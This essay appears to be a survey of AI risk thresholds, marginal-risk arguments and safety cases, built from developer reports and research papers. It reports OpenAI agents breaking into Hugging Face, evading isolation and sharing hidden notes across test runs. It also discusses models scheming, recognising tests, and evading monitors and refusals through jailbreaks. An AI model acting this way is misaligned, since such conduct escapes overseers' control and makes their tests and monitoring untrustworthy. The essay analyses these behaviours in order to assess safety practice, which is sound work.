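From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors tested and rated Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which cites the company's August risk report. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logs. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear misuse, but the discovery led it to think other unknown failures were more likely. It also raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". The threshold had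 triggered the right safeguard, but for eleven months nobody noticed that part of the traffic bypassed it.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons, and Anthropic reworded it in May 2026. It used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, Anthropic concluded that its models might give these attackers significant help but did not meet the new definition, so they might have crossed the threshold under the old wording. Anthropic said it made the change so that the threshold would more closely match the danger it worries about.

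*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, agreed that the model probably had not crossed the higher threshold. But Anthropic's decision rested on the judgment of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. For one automated test, the reviewers estimated that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. They also criticised Anthropic for not asking outsiders to check its conclusion. They thought evaluations like Anthropic's would probably be too shallow for more powerful models.

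The August report does contain some probabilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic broke down the risk of a catastrophe from a new biological weapon into three steps. Anthropic estimated a 1–10% chance that a given group tries to develop such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that it succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. With about ten such groups, multiplying the lowest figures gives a risk of 1 in 20,000 per decade, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 50.

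The high figure is about 1 in 500 a year, which is 20,000 times the illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million. It seems to cover the total risk, not only the part that Claude adds, so the comparison does not show that Claude exceeds such a limit. Anthropic rated the biological risk as low but not negligible. Mowshowitz points out that the company has no strict definition of "low", and he thinks several of the probabilities are too small, especially the chance of an accidental release.

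The ratings for other dangers are just as open to argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February rated the risk from automated research as very low. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" after a series of security incidents, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It also disclosed a more powerful internal model that it did not plan to release, but it was not slowing development generally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

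### The risk limit inside a threshold

A company that sets a capability threshold accepts the risk from models just below it. The size of that risk depends on how harm increases with the capability, which *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates for attacks by individuals. Suppose AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would add 12,000 expected deaths a year.

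If the risk rises in proportion to the ability, each percentage point adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. Imagine a company that requires safeguards only when a model adds 2 points or more. Its implied risk limit for models without safeguards is:

2 points × 1,200 deaths per point = 2,400 expected deaths a year

Above the threshold, the residual risk also depends on the safeguards. For a model that adds 10 points, with safeguards that stop 99% of the extra attacks, it is:

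10 points × 1,200 deaths per point × 0.01 = 120 expected deaths a year

The company would therefore accept up to 20 times as much risk from a weaker model as from a stronger one. To hold both to 120 deaths, it would have to lower the threshold to 0.1 points. In a trial with 1,000 graduates using the model, that is one extra success, too few to distinguish from chance. A threshold high enough to measure reliably may therefore allow far more risk than developers would be willing to state openly.

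The result depends heavily on the inputs. If only a tenth as many people wanted to carry out such an attack, the implied limit would be 240 deaths a year instead of 2,400, with the same threshold and test results. Developers can't defend a particular threshold without some view of how many attackers there are and how much damage they could do, though they could reasonably say that uncertainty about these inputs is why they prefer thresholds. They could at least publish the range of risk limits that their threshold implies.

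### Marginal risk

Developers can also justify a release by pointing to existing models. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

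Judging a model by how much risk it adds to existing models makes sense for a single decision. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one achieves little. But Raman and colleagues warned that total risk can climb if every company compares its model with the latest release. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 0.1% without AI, and a company may release any model that raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. Ten releases that each raise it by a tenth would bring the yearly chance to about 0.26%.

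| Release | Yearly risk | Increase over the previous release | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.11% | 10% | 10% |
| 8th | 0.21% | 10% | 114% |
| 16th | 0.46% | 10% | 359% |
| 24th | 0.98% | 10% | 885% |

Three companies that each released four models a year would raise the risk almost tenfold in two years without breaking the rule. If they instead had to compare each model with a world without AI, and could at most double the risk in that world, the eighth release would fail.

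Anthropic has some protection against this. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other models. If the overall risk from AI is high and Anthropic relies partly on the argument that its model adds little, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. These rules would make a gradual rise in risk easier to see, but they don't set a level at which it has to stop.

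### The developers' replies

Anthropic's main reply is that no company can control the total risk alone. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The argument supports rules that apply to every developer. It is a weaker reason for any one company to go ahead, because its competitors can make the same argument about that company.

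Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by an Anthropic employee, adds that the old commitments were never as firm as people thought. The company could always revise them, and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow in practice, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

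Anthropic has a similar answer to complaints that it rewrites its thresholds. It has revised its definition of automated research twice since February because people kept finding cases the wording handled badly. Mowshowitz accepts that some flexibility is necessary, since companies that could never relax a rule would avoid making strict ones. But he thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to change a threshold than they do now, especially when a model is about to cross it.

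Anthropic has also largely stopped specifying safeguards years in advance. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, so its recommendations for the industry now describe what a developer should be able to argue about the remaining risk and leave the choice of safeguards open. It thinks outside bodies should eventually judge whether these arguments are good enough. A capability threshold would then mainly determine when a developer has to make a safety case.

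## The view that a reasoned case should decide, with numbers as one input

The chatbot company in the gas attack example met its limit only if its safeguards failed independently. A manager who saw only the final estimate, 0.00008 successful attacks a year against a limit of 0.0001, would have had no reason to ask about that assumption.

Advocates of safety cases want the decision to rest on a written argument in which each assumption is a claim that a reviewer can challenge. The company may still have to prove that it meets a numerical limit, and its estimates can be part of the evidence, but it also has to explain why those estimates should be believed.

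Buhl and colleagues think a safety case would improve on capability thresholds too. A company can show that a model is below every threshold in its own policy, but this proves little if the thresholds are set at the wrong level. In a safety case, the company would also have to explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release.

### From tests of ability to training runs

AI researchers began with the easiest case to make, which is that a developer's model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues sketched this case in 2024. Later that year, researchers at GovAI and the British government's AI Security Institute published a template that applies the argument to cyberattacks. The developer describes the ways a model could contribute to a serious attack, chooses test tasks that represent each one, and argues that a model that fails those tasks doesn't pose the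 risk.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI model could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a stated limit, and that it can repair them in time if they weaken.

Both kinds of case are mainly about the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls for a case that covers the whole system around the model, including the other software and the people who operate it. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against values such as privacy, so the chatbot company would have to justify letting its staff read chemists' conversations. An integrated case connects technical claims to their effects on people. If engineers train a hospital's model not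 to recommend a drug that raises blood pressure to patients who already have high blood pressure, the case has to link that training to the danger for the patient. A grounded case uses established safety methods, such as starting from a list of hazards.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) propose that a safety case should cover a system's whole life, from the first design decisions to retirement.

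OpenAI moved in this direction in September 2026 with its guidelines for training runs, though it expects AI safety cases to be harder to make rigorous than those in aviation or nuclear power. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news summary, lists three technical subjects that the documentation must cover:

- **Alignment training.** The team reviews its training data and uses AI agents to find and repair faulty exercises in which the model could score well by cheating.
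- **Containment.** The team secures both the closed environment in which the model runs and the research systems that host it, and keeps testers trying to break them.
- **Monitoring.** The team's monitors have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert by a deadline, training pauses automatically.

The developer also keeps unalterable records of what its agents do. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another news summary, adds that the developer should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model. If such a model has generated training data for a second model, for example, the developer may need to remove the effects.

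### Three kinds of argument

A developer can argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the system will not use its abilities to cause one.

The first argument needs tests that the model fails, evidence that the testers got the best performance they could from it, and a margin for later improvements. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses this as its first form of safety case and requires a case based on safeguards once a model has dangerous capabilities. In practice, developers may have to switch sooner, because the first argument fails as soon as they can no longer show that the model lacks those capabilities. OpenAI reached that point with Astra's cyber capabilities about three weeks before it decided that the model had crossed the threshold.

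The second argument requires skilled people to try to defeat the safeguards, under conditions at least as favourable as real attackers would have. This argument can still hold after the model improves considerably, but each safeguard failure matters more when the model is more useful to an attacker. Clymer and colleagues find it difficult to make such a case for harms that need only a few requests, or that someone could cause within days. A more capable model may also be able to defeat some safeguards itself, so the fact that a closed environment contained an older model is weak evidence that it will contain the next one.

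The third argument should last longest in principle, because it doesn't depend on the model being weak. It needs evidence about how the model behaves when it has a chance to do harm, and about how training shaped that behaviour. Feakins and colleagues cite a test by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developers did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. A 1% rate would still mean scheming on 10,000 occasions in a million, although tests designed to provoke scheming may overstate how often it happens in normal use.

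Evidence for this argument gets weaker as models get better at recognising tests, since a model might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks training teams to watch for this. Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but that reasoning may become less informative. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni from October 2026, mentions that the reasoning of models like Astra had become harder to monitor. Even a well-meaning model can help an attacker who lies about why they are asking a question, so the third argument is not enough against misuse.

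Most real cases would have to combine the three. Clymer and colleagues rely mainly on safeguards, but they also have to show that the model will behave in use as it did in testing. To show this, they argue that the model can't cause large-scale harm by itself, and that language models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Both are claims about inability made in May 2025, so a developer that reused the case for a stronger model would have to prove them again.

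### Safeguards as a delay

The imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' example worries about novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It has trained its assistant to refuse harmful requests. It also filters the assistant's inputs and outputs, checks users' identities, bans suspicious users, and pays people who report jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past these protections.

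Experts write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. A red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer doesn't enforce bans on this team because they would interrupt the work. Instead, a second team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the first team's results.

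The yearly risk is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*. The developer calculates the risk without the assistant, then again with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

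Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If an attacker can make Q requests a day, then *r* requests take r/Q days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then:

p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

An attacker who has to evade the safeguards reaches the same chance of success, but later. Suppose an attacker needs 100 requests, at 5 a day, to have a 4% chance of success. That takes 20 days, or 80 if evading the safeguards adds 60. Suppose also that half of all attackers would keep going for 20 days but only a tenth for 80, and that nobody succeeds with partial help. With 20 attempts a year, the safeguards would then reduce expected successes from 0.4 a year to 0.08.

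In the gas attack example, each safeguard stops a fixed share of people, but here a patient attacker eventually gets through. So the result depends heavily on how long attackers persist, which a developer can hardly test.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model, "some of which are false", such as that safeguards hinder an attacker only by taking up time. They think a developer can make up for this by choosing cautious figures. Expert assessment is the only evidence for some of the most important claims, including that the requests are representative and that the figures are cautious enough. The case therefore still depends on judgment, but a reviewer can see which claims rest on judgment alone.

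The red team keeps working after release, and the developer promises to correct any dangerous trend within a month. To check that a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that works on every request. The simulated risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still needed time to use the model's help. The simulation's figures were only examples, and an attack that took days to prepare would not give the developer this extra time.

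### A skeleton case for the chatbot

Suppose the chatbot company has improved its monitoring, so that staff now miss at most 10% of the people who get past the refusals. It has also run a trial that rules out an added chance of success above 0.008, although its earlier evidence allowed for as much as 0.02. It can now try to write a safety case. The top claim might read:

> During 2027, the chatbot will add no more than 0.0001 successful gas attacks a year to the number expected in a world without AI chatbots. This claim holds only while the company runs the chatbot on its own computers, with the identity checks, refusals and monitoring described in this case.

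This is a claim about residual risk, and every part of it limits what the company has to prove. The fixed baseline prevents the company from comparing its chatbot with a rival's dangerous one. A reviewer can tell from the conditions when the claim lapses, for example if the company lets customers download the model. A claim that "the remaining risk is low" would omit these details, and nobody could show that it was false.

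The top claim has one sub-claim for each factor in the calculation. Each figure was earlier a best estimate and is now a ceiling that the company must defend.

| Sub-claim | Evaluation that supports it | Objection that would defeat it | Monitoring that would reveal an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 groups a year try to use the chatbot for a gas attack | Records of past plots, and separate estimates by several experts | The chatbot attracts groups that would not otherwise have tried | The number of different people who ask suspicious questions |
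| Without safeguards, at most half would get useful help | Novices question a version that never refuses | Better prompting methods have appeared since the test | Repeat tests with the newest methods |
| The help adds at most 0.008 to a group's chance of success | A trial with safe substitute tasks, in which one team has the chatbot and another only a search engine | Real groups work for months, but the trial lasted two weeks | Repeat trials after each update, and reports of failed plots |
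| Identity checks miss at most 20% of the groups | Hired testers try to open accounts under false names | Groups can buy accounts that have already passed the check | The price and supply of such accounts on black markets |
| Refusals fail against at most 5% of those who remain | A well-paid red team with at least the attackers' resources | Someone publishes a jailbreak that anyone can copy | A permanent red team, and rewards for reported jailbreaks |
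| Staff miss at most 10% of those who get past the refusals | Staff review conversations in which the red team beat the refusals | Groups spread their questions over many accounts | A second team rechecks conversations that raised no alarm |
| The yearly chance that someone steals and publishes the model is at most 1 in 4,000 | Simulated break-ins, and a review of who can copy the model | An employee with legitimate access copies it | Access records, and searches for leaked copies |

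The first six figures multiply to 0.00008 attacks a year. Theft adds at most 0.00002, because a published copy would restore the original risk of 0.08. The total equals the limit of 0.0001, so the company has no margin if one ceiling is too low. If someone published a jailbreak that always worked, the failure rate in the fifth row would rise from 5% to 100%, and the risk would be about 16 times the limit until the jailbreak stopped working.

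The theft claim is probably the weakest, because no realistic number of simulated break-ins could establish a figure as low as 1 in 4,000 a year. A reviewer who saw only the total of 0.0001 would not know that a fifth of it depended on that claim.

The company has to monitor each factor because it would learn almost nothing by counting attacks. Even if the true risk were 0.01 attacks a year, which is 100 times the limit, there would be a 99% chance of no attack in a given year.

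Some necessary claims do not correspond to any factor. The company must argue that it has found every important way the chatbot could contribute to a gas attack, and that the version it tested behaves like the one it sells. It must also show that the safeguards will stay on, which Anthropic could not have shown for the contractor platforms where its filters were off for eleven months.

When every figure is a ceiling, the overestimates multiply. If each of the first six figures were twice its true value, their product would be 64 times too high. Clymer and colleagues worry that overly cautious evaluations could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

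### What ALARP adds

If a risk limit were the only requirement, the company would be finished once the reviewer accepted the top claim. ALARP also requires the company to show that it could not reasonably do more, so the case needs a second claim. This could be that the company considered every further measure it knew of, adopted those that were practicable, and rejected the rest only because their cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The evidence is a list of these measures, with the cost of each, the expected reduction in risk and, for those rejected, the reason.

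The company might not have to spend much under this arithmetic. At 10 deaths per attack, the residual risk is 0.001 expected deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, eliminating this risk is worth $10,000 a year. Australian guidance uses a cost-to-benefit ratio of 10 for dams just under the limit. At that ratio, the company would have to spend up to $100,000 a year. It could refuse a fourth safeguard that cost $1 million a year, even if the safeguard prevented every gas attack.

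That would be a poor reason to refuse if the same safeguard also made cyberattacks and other misuse less likely. The company's total limit is 0.005 expected deaths a year, and removing that much risk would justify spending up to $500,000 a year at the same ratio. If other developers already used the safeguard, a British regulator would also expect the company to explain why it didn't.

Feakins and colleagues also want to use ALARP for much larger catastrophes. They point out that if the severity of human extinction is effectively infinite, even a negligible chance of it is an infinite risk. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem because a developer could go ahead once reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it was worth. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate, so somebody would first have to put a finite value on the harm or decide what probability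 of it is tolerable.

### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the practice. They mainly object that AI cases usually begin with a finished model and argue from tests that it is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. An AI developer could similarly remove dangerous material from the training data, or consider in advance whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

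They also object to particular documents. The cyber template supports one of its claims, that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, directly with evidence and doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. Another influential paper proposes turning successful arguments into fixed standards, although regulators adopted safety cases partly to get away from fixed rules.

Another problem is that many AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, which one paper defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask when a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard under such a definition, and who decides. Engineers would normally record the hazard first and then assess how likely and severe the harm is.

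These complaints matter because AI researchers recommend safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries. If AI developers do not use those industries' methods, that record provides little evidence about whether AI safety cases will work. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that the record is also limited.

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a case study of two dangers. One is that a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during training but has different ones. The case study sets out the argument as a diagram connecting goals to evidence, in a notation found in the safety cases of about three quarters of British military aircraft in 2014. The top goal is that the system does not lead to a catastrophe. The two dangers are below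 it, each with controls during development, at release and afterwards.

For weapons, the reasoning starts with the training data, which includes material that gives the model knowledge of weapons. There is too much data for the developer to remove all of that material, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to avoid harmful answers. This training doesn't always work, so the developer also trains the model to reason about its safety rules before answering. Whoever is responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept the risk that remains.

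The example shows how a case could cover a system's whole life, but not whether such a case would persuade a sceptical reviewer. The evidence comes from published research rather than tests of a particular system, and there is no estimate of the remaining risk. The only remaining risk that the weapons example mentions accepting is that feedback training makes the model more likely to flatter its users. A reviewer would want to know how likely the model still is to help with a weapon.

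The criticism also applies less to some AI work. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that some industries begin a safety case before they build the system and keep updating it, although their main example was a release decision. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as an ongoing process, with testing that continues after release. Neither group discusses design decisions in much depth. OpenAI's guidelines, published six months after the criticism, do cover training, but they came from the developer's own experience with misbehaving models, and the criticism may not have influenced them.

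*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) raises a different doubt, about whether established methods can do what Feakins and colleagues hope, though it isn't a direct reply to them. Engineers using these methods start by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate. They usually consider harm from intended use and leave out deliberate attacks. Long, a doctoral student among York's safety researchers, argues that it isn't clear how to apply these methods to advanced AI, or whether they work, because anyone who tries soon meets unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act.

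A safety case for the chatbot that considered only intended use would leave out the gas attack. If it covered only the company's own software, it would miss the black market in accounts, but if it included the black market, the company would have to answer for something it can't control.

### When the writer wants a yes

A developer usually writes a safety case because it wants to go ahead, so the people who write it may look for evidence that the system is safe and stop when they have enough. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the case already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Habli and colleagues cite the accident as a warning that a safety case can turn into paperwork that does little for safety.

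AI researchers have raised the same worry. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues, also in 2025, worried that a developer could stop testing once it had a single convincing case.

Feakins and colleagues reply that these are descriptions of bad practice. In a proper safety case, the team collects evidence about risks throughout development, and the work continues for as long as the system is in use. Feakins and colleagues fairly describe what safety engineers recommend, but the Nimrod case came from one of the industries whose practice they want AI developers to copy. An AI company racing to release a model could make the same mistake even if its staff knew the recommended practice.

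One remedy, proposed by Clymer and colleagues, is to hire a red team with a record of defeating safeguards and pay it large sums for proving the case wrong. Its members should own no shares in the company, since shareholders might profit if the safeguards appeared to hold. This works for testable claims, such as the refusal rate, but it can't show whether 20 groups a year is the right number.

Another remedy, proposed in a 2024 paper, is for reviewers to read the safety case alongside a "risk case" that sets out why the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence examined risk cases and rejected them, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a risk case would fail to expose weak claims in an AI safety case.

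OpenAI's guidelines include a similar dissent report, in which another team member looks for flaws in the safety argument and independently assesses the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to several senior people, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the training run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify its claims. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it should publish what it found.

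These rules give several people a veto, which is more than most safety cases in the AI literature provide, but all of those people work for the company. According to IT之家, the guidelines also hold the leaders in charge of a training run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. This should make them take the case seriously, but it could also encourage them to play down problems that would count against them.

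A dissent report depends on someone being willing to dissent. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak and colleagues wrote afterwards that the handling of the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. According to an Associated Press report that month, OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Whichever account is right, an employee who fears dismissal is likely to write a milder dissent report.

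## The view that safety cases cannot yet justify deploying dangerous systems

A biased author or a dissenter who is afraid to speak up can spoil a safety case that could otherwise have been good. Some researchers doubt that anyone could yet write a good safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. They object less to safety cases for weak models.

### No convincing case, even in theory

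Alek Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a policy that would require a company to argue convincingly, before deploying a model, that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. Westover, who writes for the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects that nobody knows, "even in theory", how to make such an argument for a dangerous model.

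Auditors would therefore have to judge long, confusing arguments without agreed principles, under heavy pressure to let AI progress continue. Westover expects risk assessments to produce little strong evidence of danger even when the danger is high. Companies would then carry on as before, but with the auditors' approval. Auditors could also favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety, or block development for so long that an adversary built powerful AI first.

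Without a standard, lenient auditors would approve too much and strict ones too little. The prediction that auditors would tend to be lenient is about how people act under pressure. Outside reviewers can reject an argument, as METR did when it told Anthropic that the company's February report had not adequately supported a conclusion about automated research. But METR could not halt development, and reviewers who could would face much more pressure.

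Scheming is one example of why safety cases are hard to make. According to *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, a developer might think there is an 80% chance that scheming isn't a problem, yet have no good way to tell whether its own model schemes. If models that don't scheme always pass a certain test, and half of schemers also pass because they recognise it as a test, a pass reduces the chance of scheming from 20% to about 11%. To reduce it to 1 in a million, the test would have to catch all but about 4 in every million schemers. Repeating the test would not help much, since a model that recognised it once would probably recognise it again.

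"Even in theory" is too strong if it means that nobody has outlined a case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for a system trained by debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. The case makes four claims:

- The system has become good at debating.
- A system that debates well is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest in use, because training continues after deployment.
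- It works in a setting that can tolerate some errors.

The sketch identifies research problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument was compelling, so it doesn't show that a developer could make the case today. The fourth claim also limits what the case could justify. People who check a research assistant's work may tolerate one dishonest answer in 10,000, but they could not tolerate that rate if a single answer could start an epidemic.

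### Danger before deployment

Westover's other main objection would apply even if regulators had a "magic box" that could tell whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. Thieves could still steal a company's research methods and use them to build a dangerous model, even if the company never built one. Companies would also have a reason to avoid public releases and any tests in which a model might misbehave, so people would know less about what AI can do.

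Westover compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may go over it if the brakes are weaker than expected. Waiting to slow down also makes it harder to persuade other countries to do the same. A company that slows down now despite the drawbacks shows that it is serious, but a promise to stop at some unknown future date is hard to believe.

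OpenAI's experience over the year supports part of this view. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's own tests, so a rule about deployment alone would not have prevented the break-in. However, developers can make a safety case before deployment. OpenAI's guidelines require safety documentation during training, and the skeleton safety case for the chatbot included a claim about theft. A developer could also use a safety margin to stop well before the point of danger. The theft of research methods is harder to cover, because the thief can use them to build a model outside the scope of the original company's safety case.

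### What Westover would do instead

Westover wants the United States to slow AI development now, and suggests several stopgap rules. The rules could bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or from using any model made after January 2026. They could instead cut the computing budget for AI research to zero, or to 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Under this proposal, companies would meanwhile secure themselves against foreign governments and work on alignment, and researchers would develop a science of risk assessment. Governments would seek an international ban until people knew how to build powerful AI safely. If that failed, the United States would sabotage Chinese development to gain time for safety work.

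Westover accepts that risk assessment is important for choosing the right pace and wants governments to consider it alongside other evidence. The disagreement is about whether to wait for better methods before slowing down.

These alternatives also require someone to judge how much risk is too much. A government would have to choose between a computing budget of zero and one of 10%, and later decide when the ban could end. Showing that people had learned to build powerful AI safely would probably require an argument much like a safety case. The stopgap rules are still easier to enforce, because an inspector can check a model's age without deciding whether a complicated argument is sound. But age is a crude measure of danger, since a six-month-old model may be dangerous too.

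Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), is more hopeful about building AI safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster and argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train models, examine their internal workings and hold them back when something seems wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Westover's colleague Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

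Lifland also quotes Amodei's statement that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Under that rule, Anthropic continues unless it becomes convinced that safe AI is impossible, whereas a safety-case rule would require it to stop unless it could show that its system was safe.

### System boundaries, operating conditions and harm

Long worries that safety engineering runs into unsolved questions about agents. This worry concerns an earlier stage of the work, because engineers have to decide what a system includes, where it will operate and what counts as harm before they can argue that it is safe.

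The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the first difficulty. Petri Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, describes how OpenAI's agents turned an internal tool for distributing software into a message board and used it to share discoveries between test runs that were supposed to be independent. Autio, who develops products and is not writing about safety cases, asks what "the agent" was. It could have been the model, one running copy of it, a copy with its tools and memory, or the whole group. Each answer suggests a different fix. A safety case based on tests of single copies could be wrong about the group even if it is right about every copy.

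A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it should be safe, which for a driverless car might be motorways in dry weather. A safety case covers only those conditions, so engineers need not consider every strange situation. OpenAI, however, had tried to isolate its agents from the internet, but the agents found ways around the controls. Any safety case that relied on that isolation would have assumed a condition that the agents could change.

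Long points out that definitions of harm also vary. A car crash is clearly harm, but it is less clear whether an agent has caused harm when it collects passwords it never uses. If the definition covers only the final disaster, the safety case may leave out the steps that lead to it, but if it covers every suspicious act, the developer may have to show that the system almost never does anything odd.

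*Safety Cases* (2024) offers a practical way to deal with the boundary. Developers divide the whole system into smaller ones, such as an agent and the program that monitors its outputs. They argue that each smaller system is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, then look for ways that several could cause one together. This second step could help them anticipate something like the message board, but it doesn't ensure that they will think of it.

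Engineers might manage without a complete theory of agents if they could detect when a system left its intended conditions and stop it in time. However, *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* doubts that anyone can give strong assurances about a system not designed for formal verification (mathematical proof that it behaves as specified), or that such assurances would come in time to introduce advanced AI safely. Formal verification would be a demanding standard for a dam too, and a safety case can rest on weaker evidence if the risk limit allows it.

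### Opponents instead of faulty parts

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that safety engineering is a poor model for AI. Engineers understand and can test the parts of an aircraft, which is difficult to make safe because it has so many of them. An AI system may have far fewer parts, but one of them is a model that nobody understands well. The danger comes from an opponent, either the model itself or a person using it. Shlegeris thought attempts to adapt safety cases to opponents were still experimental.

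For example, suppose a monitor blocks 999 of 1,000 possible ways to steal some data. A faulty program that tries one at random succeeds 1 time in 1,000, but an opponent who can work out which one the monitor misses succeeds every time. The monitor is the same in both cases, so its score on a random test doesn't measure how well it would stop an opponent.

In the discussion that followed, Shlegeris conceded that a safety case might, in theory, not have to treat the AI as an opponent. In 2025 he helped sketch a safety case for an agent that a company uses internally, and this one does account for the possibility that the AI is hostile. A red team builds models that try to steal data, and the company argues that its controls would stop them. Clymer and colleagues' safety case on misuse similarly accounts for determined human attackers.

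These sketches, though both hypothetical, answer the claim that a safety case cannot deal with opponents. They rely on a red team at least as good at attacking as the real opponent. Once a model can devise attacks that the team can't, a failed attack by the team is much weaker evidence of safety.

### What an unfinished case is good for

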